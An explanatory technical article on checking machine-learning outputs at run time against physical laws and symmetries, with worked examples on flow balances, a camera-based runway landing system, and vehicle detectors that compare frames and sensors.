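# Checking AI outputs at run time against physical laws and known symmetries

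## What a run-time check tests, and what passing it means

A run-time check tests each output of a machine-learning model during use, before anyone acts on it. Some checks compare the output with a law of physics, such as the conservation of mass. Others alter the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, for example by mirroring a camera image, and test whether the output changes as it should. Neither kind requires knowing the correct answer. A learned model can return a confident answer that breaks a law of physics, and a short calculation can sometimes detect the error. Engineers have therefore tried such checks on aircraft landing aids, vehicle detectors, weather forecasts, power grids and engine maintenance.

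The obvious alternative, comparing the answer with the truth, is rarely possible when it would help. For example, nobody can score a forecast for tomorrow until tomorrow. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run learned models at banks, online shops and technology firms. Participants described worse cases, in which acting on a model's prediction hides the outcome. If a hospital treats a patient early because a model predicted a relapse, nobody learns whether the patient would have relapsed untreated. Meanwhile, a model that has gone wrong still returns a number of the right form, without crashing or giving an error message.

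Some of these teams relied on what they knew about their field. One knew that about 5% of its cases should be positive, so it treated a jump to 20% as a sign that either the population or the model had changed. A law of physics is a similar kind of rule, but it is much better established and can be applied to a single answer, while the 5% rule needs a large batch.

### One junction, three flows

Take a water pipe that splits in two. No water appears or vanishes at the junction, so the flow in must equal the two flows out. A model predicts all three flows, in litres per second. Write x for the predicted inflow and y and z for the predicted outflows. The residual is the amount by which an output fails to satisfy an equation it should satisfy, here

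r = x − y − z.

If a model predicts that 10 units of water flow in and that 6 and 4 flow out, the residual (inflow minus outflow) is 0. If it predicts 10 in and 6 and 5 out, the residual is −1. More water leaves than enters, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong, but the residual does not show which.

Now suppose the true inflow is 10 and the true outflows are 6 and 4, but the model predicts 11, 7 and 4. The predicted inflow and first outflow are each too high by 1, so the errors cancel and the residual is 0. Satisfying the balance is therefore necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient, because many wrong answers satisfy it too. The residual depends only on the error in the inflow minus the errors in the outflows, so the check misses any errors for which that difference is zero. Errors can cancel in the same way in equations with many unknowns.

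The balance also doesn't limit how wrong a passing answer can be. A prediction of 1,000 litres per second in and 600 and 400 out passes. Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, for models of systems that change over time, such as the atmosphere. They consider all candidate laws of motion that satisfy every constraint under test, and measure the greatest distance between the true law and any of the others. Adding a valid constraint never increases that distance, but the distance can remain large, or even infinite. At the junction, adding the constraint that no pipe carries more than 12 litres per second rules out the prediction of 1,000 in, but not the prediction of 11 in and 7 and 4 out.

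*Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) contains evidence that an accurate model can still violate physical laws, so a run-time check can find errors even in such a model. Its networks could approximate the motion of simple objects without conserving energy. In motions from a diffusion model (a network that generates data by removing noise step by step), the energy along a single path fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times more than in the simulated true paths. The ratio is so large partly because energy in the true paths should barely fluctuate, but the violation is real. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026) gives a reason why accurate models can violate these laws. Processes with different conservation properties can produce the same data, so a model that fits the data well may not obey the law.

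### Four kinds of constraint

The balance at the junction is exact if the equation includes every flow in and out. If half a litre per second leaks out at the joint, the true flows might be 10, 6 and 3.5 litres per second, and the correct answer has a residual of 0.5 litres per second. Mass is still conserved, but the equation omits the leak. *Physical AI* (2026) includes the corresponding rule for evaluating learned models of physical systems, which is not to impose an isolated system's conservation law on a system that is open or driven from outside.

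An approximate law omits an effect that is usually small but can add up. A pendulum loses little of its energy in one swing but most of it over many swings. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) describes an energy-conserving model that was wrong for a system with drag because it could not lose energy. A run-time check built on the same law would flag correct predictions that the motion slows down.

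An engineering limit is a range, or a rate of change, within which equipment should stay. Suppose the first outlet pipe is rated for 8 litres per second. A prediction of 10 litres per second in, with 9 leaving through the first outlet and 1 through the second, balances but breaks the limit. It is unacceptable as a command to the valves, but as a forecast it may be right, and may be the warning an operator needs. Some limits are firmer than a pipe's rating because no real system can break them. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a review of methods for predicting wear in equipment, lists a battery's charge, which must lie between empty and full, and the length of a crack, which cannot be negative. The review also criticizes researchers for often claiming "physical consistency" without a shared definition. This matters because the term could cover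 both staying within a rating and avoiding an impossible value.

The fourth kind, an invariance, is a known change to the input that should leave the answer the same or change it in a known way. For the junction, one such change is to list the two outlets in the opposite order. A model that returned 10, 6 and 4 should now return 10, 4 and 6. If it returns 10, 5 and 5, at least one of its two answers is wrong. Software testers call a rule that links the answers to two related inputs a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and uses squaring as an example. A number and its negative have the same square, so a tester can catch a faulty squaring routine without knowing any correct squares. One such rule works for any number of inputs, so it takes little effort to use.

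A wrong answer can pass the swap test, just as it can satisfy the balance equation. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned control policies, describes these relations as necessary but not sufficient properties of a correct program. For example, a model that returns 10, 5 and 5 for both orders of the outlets passes both tests even though it is wrong both times.

Someone also has to establish that the relation holds. It still holds if the outlets are relabelled, but not if the pipes themselves are exchanged and one of them runs uphill. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) sets out a screening procedure for this problem. Besides "pass" and "fail", the procedure has separate verdicts for cases outside the relation's domain and for numerical tolerance issues, so a violation does not automatically count against the model.

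Measurements on language models give a rough idea of how often an invariance check passes a wrong answer or fails a right one. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers 561,267 groups of related inputs in which the correct answer to the original input was known. In about 27% of the groups, the original answer was wrong but the relation held. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, probably because the model got the altered input wrong. Rules about rewording a text are looser than physical rules, so these percentages should not be applied to physics.

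### Choosing a tolerance

Correct answers seldom have a residual of exactly zero, because numbers get rounded, sensors are noisy, and a check often uses a coarser version of the equations than the one that produced the reference answer. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) tests predicted airflow in this way and shows that even its reference solutions have a nonzero residual. A check therefore needs a tolerance, the largest violation it accepts without raising an alarm.

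Suppose a water company accepts any predicted flow within 0.3 of the true value and sets the check's tolerance at 0.5. The true flows are again 10, 6 and 4, and the model predicts 10.3, 5.8 and 3.8. All three predictions are acceptable, but the residual is 0.7, so the check raises a false alarm, which is an alarm on an acceptable output. The company could prevent false alarms by raising the tolerance to 0.9, the largest residual that three acceptable errors can produce. But then a prediction of 10, 6 and 4.8 would pass with a residual of −0.8, even though the last flow is off by 0.8. This is a missed error, a wrong output that passes the check, and the old tolerance would have caught it. A prediction of 11, 7 and 4 is also wrong, but it passes at any tolerance because its residual is zero.

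Conformal calibration sets such a threshold from data. Engineers run the model on n cases held out of training and score each one by the size of its residual. To keep the alarm rate at or below a chosen level α, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and set the tolerance to the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest score. A new case then has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the tolerance, whatever the model and the distribution of its residuals. The only condition is that the new case is exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means, roughly, that it comes from the same mix of circumstances. A new pump or an exceptional drought can break that condition.

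The 10% is also an average, a limit that *Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes for its own method. If one case in twenty comes from a day of heavy rain, the check could reject every heavy-rain prediction and one in twenty of the others, and still stay within 10% overall.

What the guarantee covers depends on the score. If the true flows are on record for the held-out cases, engineers can use the actual error as the score, which gives a band around each prediction that contains the truth at least 90% of the time. Often no such record exists. In *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for one. They work with surrogate models, which are learned models that replace a slow physical simulation, and use the residual itself as the score, since the true solution has a residual of zero by definition. This saves many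 slow simulations, but the guarantee then applies to the size of the residual, and Gopakumar and colleagues state that it does not place the true solution inside the bounds. The tolerance limits how often the check raises an alarm, but not how many wrong answers pass it.

*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* combines the two scores. Its method needs true answers for calibration, and widens the band in proportion to 1 + λ|r|, where r is the residual and λ is a weight that the user picks. A prediction that satisfies the law therefore gets the narrowest band available, even if it is wrong. With λ = 1 and a basic half-width of 0.5, the prediction 10, 6 and 5 has a residual of −1, which doubles the half-width to 1. The band for the last flow then runs from 4 to 6, which just includes the true 4. The prediction 11, 7 and 4 has a residual of 0, so the half-width stays at 0.5, and the band for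 the inflow runs from 10.5 to 11.5, which excludes the true 10.

### Other safeguards that use physics or run beside the model

Much research builds physics into the model instead of checking its output. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways to do this, including adding a penalty for violations to the training objective. The penalty acts only during training, so the finished model can still return a violation such as 10, 6 and 5. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) argues that minimizing a penalty encourages a small residual, but a verified claim needs a bound or an acceptance criterion. A run-time check applies such a criterion to each output.

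Another way is to build the law into the model's architecture, so that it also holds during use. The model might predict only the inflow and the first outflow, and obtain the second outflow by subtraction. Its answers then always balance, which makes the balance check useless. If the model predicts 11 and 7, the second outflow is 4 and the residual is 0, as it would be for any other pair of numbers. A check needs redundancy, meaning measurements or outputs beyond the minimum that fixes the answer. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) includes a worked example of a network with meters on only three of its streams. The flow balance improved the estimates for two of them but not the third, because no combination of the other meters could be used to check that reading.

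A proof made before deployment covers every input within its assumptions, while a run-time check covers only the output it examines. Proofs about large networks are hard to get, and engineers can't monitor every property they can prove. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some properties depend on hidden physical states or on the future, and others take too long to evaluate while the machine is running.

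Detectors of unfamiliar inputs instead test whether an input resembles the training data. A model can still be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one. Using the model's own confidence takes even less computation but is less reliable. In their survey *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) observe that networks tend to be highly confident and wrong in unfamiliar situations. They add that no run-time monitor replaces rigorous testing beforehand.

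*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts run-time monitors into three groups. The first group tests whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers intended, the second checks for unfamiliar inputs, and the third checks for signs of error in the model's internal activity or output. Checks against a physical law or an invariance belong to the third group, under what the paper calls consistency-based methods. Dario and colleagues tried one monitor from each group on a network that finds runways in images, but the one from the third group used internal activity and no physical law. The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Together the monitors rejected roughly half of those wrong answers, but they also rejected correct answers on another 31% of all the images. Dario and colleagues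 consider that rate of false rejections too high for a safety-critical system. Physical checks have to strike a better balance between catching errors and rejecting correct answers to be worth using. Evidence from live use is scarce for all kinds of monitors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Nine of them evaluate it in live production, and 45 offer no formal evaluation.

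### Reject, repair or hand over

When an output fails the check, a system can reject it, repair it, or hand the case to a person or another system. Rejection is the simplest option. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) treats it as an example of "safe fail" design, an old engineering practice that includes devices such as the electrical fuse, which leave a system safe when it stops working.

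Repair replaces the output with a nearby one that satisfies the law. *Learning Under Laws* (2025) does this for simulated fluids by dividing space into small cells, computing a residual for each, and projecting the prediction onto the set of answers where every residual is zero. For 10, 6 and 5, the nearest balanced answer is about 10.33, 5.67 and 4.67. If the truth is 10, 6 and 4, the repair reduces the total squared error from 1 to 0.67. But the two flows that were right are now wrong, and the residual, which was the only sign of an error, is now zero. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) describes the same problem in industrial flow meters, where a systematic error in one sensor also biases the repaired values, so engineers try to find and remove the faulty reading first. In more complicated physics, repair may not reduce the error at all. Jabbary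 and Ghanavati found that the residual was good at identifying bad airflow predictions, but that reducing it did not make the predictions more accurate.

Handing over means another source supplies the answer. Gopakumar and colleagues propose sending rejected cases to the slow numerical solver that the learned model was meant to replace. In other systems, a person examines the case or a simpler controller with verified behaviour takes over. The choice often depends on how much time there is. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a person can step in only when the decision can wait, and that a system working in milliseconds needs something closer to the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train in a reasonable way.

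## A landing system that tests whether its runway corners fit a real runway

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a camera image of the runway to estimate a landing aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway. Researchers at Stanford University developed the system with A³, a unit of Airbus. A neural network marks the runway's four corners in the image. The real positions of those corners are known, so a solver can search for the pose that would make them appear where the network marked them.

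For each corner, the network returns a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate, each with a standard deviation that estimates the likely size of its error. The version that Valentin and colleagues used to evaluate the runway check had a mean error of 0.8 pixels on validation images. But they warn that the standard deviations are reliable only where the model generalizes well, so they also check whether all four corners could belong to the known runway.

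### A test borrowed from satellite navigation

The test adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* explains that a receiver has to solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the offset of its own clock. Distances to four satellites are just enough to do this, so they always fit, even when one is wrong. A fifth distance is redundant, so if it disagrees with the other four, at least one of the five is wrong. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) notes that a receiver needs a sixth satellite to exclude the faulty one. With only five, leaving out any one produces a perfect fit, so the receiver can't tell which is faulty.

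For the runway, the test runs as follows:

1. Find the pose that brings the projected corners as close as possible to the predicted ones, giving less weight to coordinates with a large standard deviation.
2. Project the four known corners back into the image from that pose.
3. Subtract the projected coordinates from the predicted ones, which gives eight residuals.
4. Divide each residual by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up.
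5. Raise an alarm if the sum is larger than ordinary errors would plausibly produce.

If the network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with the standard deviations it reports, the sum follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of variables is called the degrees of freedom. Here it is two, because the eight coordinates have to determine six unknowns (three for position and three for orientation). The chance that the sum exceeds a value s is then exp(−s/2), so a threshold of 9.21 would give a false alarm on 1% of acceptable images.

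Joerger and Pervan illustrate RAIM with a smaller problem, in which three direct readings of one unknown also leave two degrees of freedom. Suppose three altimeters measure an aircraft's height, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the true height is 100 metres. If they read 100, 100 and 106, the best estimate is the average, 102. The residuals are −2, −2 and 4, and their squares add up to 24, far above the threshold of 9.21, so the test raises an alarm.

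Suppose instead that all three read 106, perhaps because someone set them to the wrong air pressure. The average is 106 and every residual is zero, so the test passes. But the estimate is wrong by 6 metres, three times the error in the case that raised the alarm.

If two altimeters read 106 and one reads 100, the sum is again 24 and the test raises an alarm. But the outlier is the correct reading, so discarding it would make the estimate worse.

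### Errors that look like another pose

The runway test has the same blind spot. If the pose changes by a small amount d, a vector of six numbers, the eight image coordinates move by approximately Hd, where H is an 8×6 matrix that gives how far each coordinate moves for each kind of pose change. Assume every coordinate has already been divided by its standard deviation, and let e be the network's eight errors.

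The least-squares fit responds to these errors by shifting the pose by H†e, where H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. Projecting the corners back from the shifted pose moves them by HH†e. The residual is whatever part of the error this movement leaves unexplained:

r = e − HH†e = (I − HH†)e.

If the errors equal Hd for some pose change d, the estimated pose is wrong by exactly d, but r is zero because H†H is the identity matrix and so HH†Hd = Hd. With the altimeters, H is a column of three ones, H†e is the average of the three errors, and r is each error minus that average.

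The formula holds only for small errors, but the blind spot exists for large ones too. Any four points that match how the runway would look from another pose will fit that pose perfectly. If the network marked the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the test would pass and the aircraft would compute its position relative to the wrong runway. Tests that check power grid meter readings against a model of the grid use the same algebra and have the same blind spot.

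The fit absorbs errors in six of the eight independent directions they can take. If the scaled errors are independent and equally large on average, only a quarter of their total squared size remains in the residual.

An error in one corner always leaves some mismatch with the runway's geometry. The other three corners supply six coordinates, enough to fix the pose locally, so no small change of pose can explain the error in the fourth. Errors in two corners can go undetected, because the remaining two supply only four coordinates for six unknowns. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, a follow-up from the same institutions, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) therefore monitor only single-corner faults when four corners are available. Even with a single fault, the test cannot identify the wrong corner, because any three corners fit some pose exactly.

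The system can gain redundancy if the network locates more points, such as markings along the runway, or if another instrument supplies some of the unknowns. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbus landing system that can take the aircraft's orientation from its inertial sensors. Three unknowns then remain, so the four corners leave five degrees of freedom instead of two. However, an error in the inertial sensors now affects the answer.

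### A mistake in the printed rule

Valentin and colleagues' pseudocode differs from step 5. It rejects a prediction if the chi-square probability density at the observed sum is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density at a sum of s is ½exp(−s/2), which is highest, at 0.5, for a perfect fit (s = 0). A sum of 24 has a density of about 0.000003, so the rule, taken literally, rejects the perfect fit and accepts the bad one.

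The paper's text describes the usual test, which raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold set by a chosen false-alarm probability, so the pseudocode probably contains a mistake. Reversing the inequality would fix it for four corners, but not for five or more. With five or more, the sum has at least four degrees of freedom and its density is also low near zero, so the reversed rule would reject unusually good fits as well as bad ones. The tail test avoids this by computing the probability of a sum at least as large as the observed one and rejecting the prediction if that probability is below the chosen false-alarm rate.

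The pseudocode also removes the part of the error that a pose change can explain before scaling by the standard deviations. Bruvik and colleagues scale first, which is the order the chi-square distribution requires when the standard deviations differ.

### Tests with artificial mistakes

Valentin and colleagues tested the check on 1,261 validation images from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public set of runway images with labelled corners. They first calculated the sum for each of the network's unaltered predictions. The sums closely followed the theoretical chi-square distribution, so the false-alarm rate on images like these should be close to the one the engineers choose.

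In one example, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. To simulate this error on all the validation images, Valentin and colleagues kept the predictions and moved the reference points by 184 metres. In their plot, the sums for these cases are clearly separated from the normal ones, but they don't report a detection rate or a count of false alarms.

This artificial fault displaces two corners, so the redundancy count doesn't guarantee that the test will detect it. The test does detect it, because the fault changes the runway's proportions, and no camera position makes a runway look like a shorter one of the same width. If the network had placed all four corners as if the whole runway were 184 metres closer, the residual would have been zero and the computed position would have been wrong by 184 metres.

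The experiment therefore shows that the check can detect one serious kind of mistake, but it is still unknown how many of the network's own mistakes it would catch. The images also make the task easier than a real approach. Valentin and colleagues cropped each image to include the whole runway, so the network never had to find the runway first. They also chose validation images at random. Dario and colleagues, who used the same dataset, kept all images of a runway in the same split, because they are so similar that a random split leaks training data into the test.

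LARD was not made for this kind of experiment. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PASS* that it consists mainly of separate, mostly synthetic images and has no controlled disturbances. Their simulator generates whole approaches with adjustable sensor errors and a known true position at every moment. Engineers could use such data to measure how large an error must be before a check detects it.

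The check takes little computation because the system has to fit a pose anyway, and the check adds only a calculation with a small matrix. The networks process 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop.

### When the predicted uncertainty is wrong

The test divides by the network's own standard deviations, so errors in them change its results. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. If all the true errors are 20% larger than stated, the sum is 44% too large on average. A threshold meant to give false alarms on 1% of images would then give them on about 4%, and one meant to give them on 1 in 100,000 would give them on about 1 in 3,000.

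Standard deviations that are too large make the test less sensitive. If each altimeter reported a standard deviation of 2 metres instead of 1, the readings 100, 100 and 106 would produce a sum of 6 instead of 24, and the test would miss the fault. Valentin and colleagues describe this loss of sensitivity, but then contradict themselves by recommending slight underconfidence because it keeps the test *more* sensitive. Underconfidence may still be safer for other parts of the system, which will rely less on a pose with a large stated uncertainty.

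The predicted uncertainties can fail in fog. Klushyn and colleagues trained their system on more than a million real images from approaches and landings, and its corner uncertainties were well calibrated on ordinary images. But on a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport, the network failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainties did not consistently reflect the failures. A geometric test could help in such frames, because misplaced corners with small predicted uncertainties produce a large sum unless they happen to fit another pose.

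The chi-square distribution also assumes that the errors at the four corners are independent. If a camera has tilted slightly in its mount, all four corners shift in nearly the same direction, and the fit mostly accounts for the shift by changing the aircraft's estimated orientation. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets worse as the errors become more correlated, and that it can miss a fault completely when the correlation is perfect. Better estimates of each corner's uncertainty would not solve this, because they don't capture the correlation between corners.

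### How wrong a passing pose can be

In aviation, RAIM both detects faults and computes a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if the test has missed a fault. If the bound exceeds the alert limit, the largest error that is safe for the operation, the system flags itself as unavailable.

The altimeter example shows where such a bound comes from. An error f in one reading moves the average by f/3 and adds two thirds of f² to the sum. Ignoring noise, a single error of up to 3.7 metres keeps the sum below the threshold of 9.21 and shifts the average by up to 1.2 metres. But noise in the other readings can partly mask the fault. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) explains that a fault right at the threshold goes undetected about half the time. A protection level therefore has to allow for larger faults, up to the size at which the chance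 of missing one is acceptably small.

Bruvik and colleagues make the corresponding calculation for runway corners. Their bound for each component of the pose is

PL = gλ + kσ.

Here g is the pose error per unit of residual for the most damaging single-corner fault. This ratio is large when a fault moves the pose a lot but produces only a small residual. λ is the largest residual a fault could produce and still go undetected with the permitted probability, and the term kσ allows for ordinary noise.

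They applied the formula to a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with one pixel of noise in each coordinate. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the bound on the aircraft's position along the runway exceeds 700 metres. The sideways and vertical bounds are roughly ten times tighter. The bound along the runway is looser because, seen head-on, moving forward and pitching the nose change the image in almost the same way, so a fault can easily pass for a change in distance. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors would be much smaller, but an aircraft can't rely on a position that might be wrong by 700 metres without warning.

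Redundant measurements greatly reduce the bounds. If another instrument supplies the orientation, the bound along the runway falls below 140 metres at the same distance, and the sideways and vertical bounds fall to about 2.5 and 6 metres. At 1 kilometre, with the orientation unknown, using 30 points instead of 4 reduces the bound along the runway from over 400 metres to under 26.

The bounds depend on an assumed fault rate of 1 in 10,000 for each corner. Satellite operators can estimate such rates from historical records, but Bruvik and colleagues know of no equivalent for neural networks and leave the measurement to future work. With four corners, the calculation also leaves out faults in two or more corners at once, such as mistaking the far end of the runway.

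### Monitors that do not use the runway's shape

The experiment by Dario and colleagues provides a rough baseline for judging a geometric check. They trained a small object detector to draw a box around the runway, using 6,410 synthetic LARD images of 22 runways, and tested it on images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that scored below 0.7 on a standard measure of overlap with the true box. The error rate of about 20% mentioned earlier is based on this strict standard.

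The first of their three monitors tested whether the aircraft's position and orientation lay within a defined approach cone, using data that would come from other sensors. The second measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and rejected extreme values. The third compared activity near the detector's output with activity recorded during correct detections. The two middle columns of the table are percentages of all test images.

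| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal activity | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Rejecting images at random would produce a share of about 20% in that column, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at picking out the detector's errors on this test set, though neither was designed to look for errors directly. The monitor of internal activity, which examined how the detector responded, did better.

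The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. In the heaviest simulated fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images. The monitor of image properties rejected nearly all of these errors, but it also rejected so many correct answers that only about 5% of images got through. With the heaviest random noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The same monitor rejected every image, while the monitor of internal activity caught errors on only 4.7% of images. With milder damage, a medium amount of frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and each monitor caught errors on only about 6% of images.

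The geometric check that Valentin and colleagues use would not have worked on the detector's output, because a box has only four independent coordinates. A pose has six unknowns, so determining it takes at least six coordinates, and the check needs more than that.

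## Vehicle detectors tested for objects that vanish, overlap or do not match the radar

A box around a car in a single image, like a box around a runway, has too few coordinates for a geometric check. But a car stays in view for many video frames, and a self-driving vehicle usually observes it with several sensors, so detections can be compared across frames and sensors. A real car doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second, and if a laser scanner detects it, a camera pointing the same way usually should too.

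In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turned such expectations into short programs. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, which is zero if the function finds nothing wrong. It is named after the assertions that programmers have used since the 1940s to catch impossible values in ordinary software. Most of the paper's examples compare outputs with each other, though an assertion can also compare a model's output for an image with its output for an altered copy.

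### A car that flickers

Object detectors often process each video frame separately, so they can find a car in one frame, miss it in the next and find it again in the one after. The flicker assertion looks for this pattern:

1. Run the detector on each frame to get a set of boxes.
2. Give each new box an identifier, and keep it for as long as the object persists from frame to frame.
3. Record whether each identifier is present or absent in every frame.
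4. Raise an alarm if an identifier switches between present and absent more than once within a chosen time T.

Suppose T is one second and the detector misses a car only in the second of three frames. Its output switches twice in a fraction of a second, from present to absent and back, so the assertion raises an alarm. A car that drives into view and stays causes only one switch, which is allowed.

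The same code can check a network that classifies heart rhythms. European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A label that changes to atrial fibrillation and back within 30 seconds is therefore suspect.

The flicker assertion can't raise its alarm until the car reappears, because a car that vanishes and stays missing makes only one switch, just like a car that has driven away. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a vehicle approaches a stopped car. The vehicle's tracking software drops the car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. The flicker assertion would raise no alarm during those 14 frames.

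### A camera and a lidar that disagree

The sensor-agreement assertion compares a camera detector with a detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It projects each three-dimensional lidar box onto the camera image and adds one to the score if no camera box overlaps it. If camera boxes overlap only two of three lidar boxes, the score is 1. Either the lidar detector has reported a nonexistent car or the camera detector has missed a real one.

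The sample code in Kang and colleagues' paper loops over only the lidar boxes. A pedestrian whom only the camera detects adds nothing to the score, so the code can't reveal that the lidar missed someone. A second loop over the camera boxes would fix that.

They tried six assertions on four tasks: analysing faces in television news, detecting vehicles in street video, detecting vehicles from a self-driving car, and classifying heart rhythms. For each assertion, they checked 50 randomly chosen flagged cases by hand to see whether the model had made a mistake.

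| Assertion | Raises an alarm when | Lines of code, including helper functions | Alarms that were real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 39 | 100% |
| Heart rhythm | The label changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% |
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon returns | 60 | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 35 | 88% |
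| Overlap | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 28 | 100% |
| Sensor agreement | Lidar and camera boxes do not match | 28 | 98% |

The programs are short, and their alarms were nearly always right. In the six cases where the "appear" assertion flagged an error the detector had not made, the mistake was in matching boxes between frames. But the samples are small, so even 50 correct alarms out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 94%. The news recordings also came from a set already known to be problematic, which makes an alarm more likely to be right.

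Assertions can also find errors that a model makes with high confidence. Kang and colleagues examined the ten most confident errors that each assertion found in the street video. Some had higher confidence than about 94% of all the detector's boxes, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence boxes would have missed them. For flicker, they used the average confidence of the surrounding boxes, because a missing box has no confidence score.

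They did not thoroughly test the assertions in real-time systems, and they warn that the extra computation could matter in a self-driving car. A low frame rate can also rule out an assertion. They could not use the flicker assertion on the self-driving data because it has only two labelled frames per second.

### High precision and unknown misses

The percentages in the last column measure precision, the share of alarms that point to real errors. Recall, the share of real errors that raise an alarm, can be low even when precision is high. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 errors and an assertion raises 50 alarms, 49 of them correct. The assertion's precision is 98%, but it misses 951 errors. Measuring recall would require finding the errors among the outputs that passed, and Kang and colleagues checked only outputs that raised an alarm.

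*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a later system that found some of the errors such rules miss. Fixy learns from existing labelled data what sizes and speeds are normal for each kind of object, then ranks tracks (sequences of boxes for one object) by how unusual they are. The researchers first removed every error that the flicker, appear and overlap rules had found in five scenes of lidar data. Of the tracks that Fixy then ranked in the top ten, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% of predictions picked because the model was unsure about them. Many of the erroneous tracks had no gaps and lasted for more than two frames, so the flicker and appear rules could not have flagged them.

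The paper also measures recall, but for mistakes by human labellers. In one 15-second scene that experts checked exhaustively, Fixy found 18 of the 24 objects that the labellers had missed. It looks for consistent model detections that have no human label, so it can't find an object that the model missed too. Fixy is meant for reviewing recorded data and takes up to five seconds to process a 15-second scene.

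### Objects that both sensors miss

The evidence about misses is better for checks that compare two sensors. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and noted which detector found each of 187,544 labelled objects. They aimed to improve systems that combine the two sensors, but their results also show what an agreement check could detect.

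| Objects | Found by neither | Lidar only | Camera only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2% | 22.4% | 8.6% | 37.8% |
| Cars | 23.0% | 19.6% | 5.3% | 52.1% |
| Pedestrians | 37.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 28.4% |
| Bicycles | 46.0% | 18.5% | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| Within 10 m | 5.2% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 70.9% |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 46.2% |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 26.9% | 7.7% | 30.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 58.3% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 19.1% |

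A check that compares the two detectors' lists can raise an alarm when only one detector finds an object, but it passes when both miss it. About half of the objects that at least one detector missed were missed by both. This share rose from 18% within 10 metres to 72% beyond 50 metres.

The camera detector missed 53.6% of all objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 21% of objects. The actual figure was 31%, partly because distant objects are hard for both detectors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) includes a simpler experiment, in which networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions. It led to the same warning, that networks with different sources of data may not fail independently.

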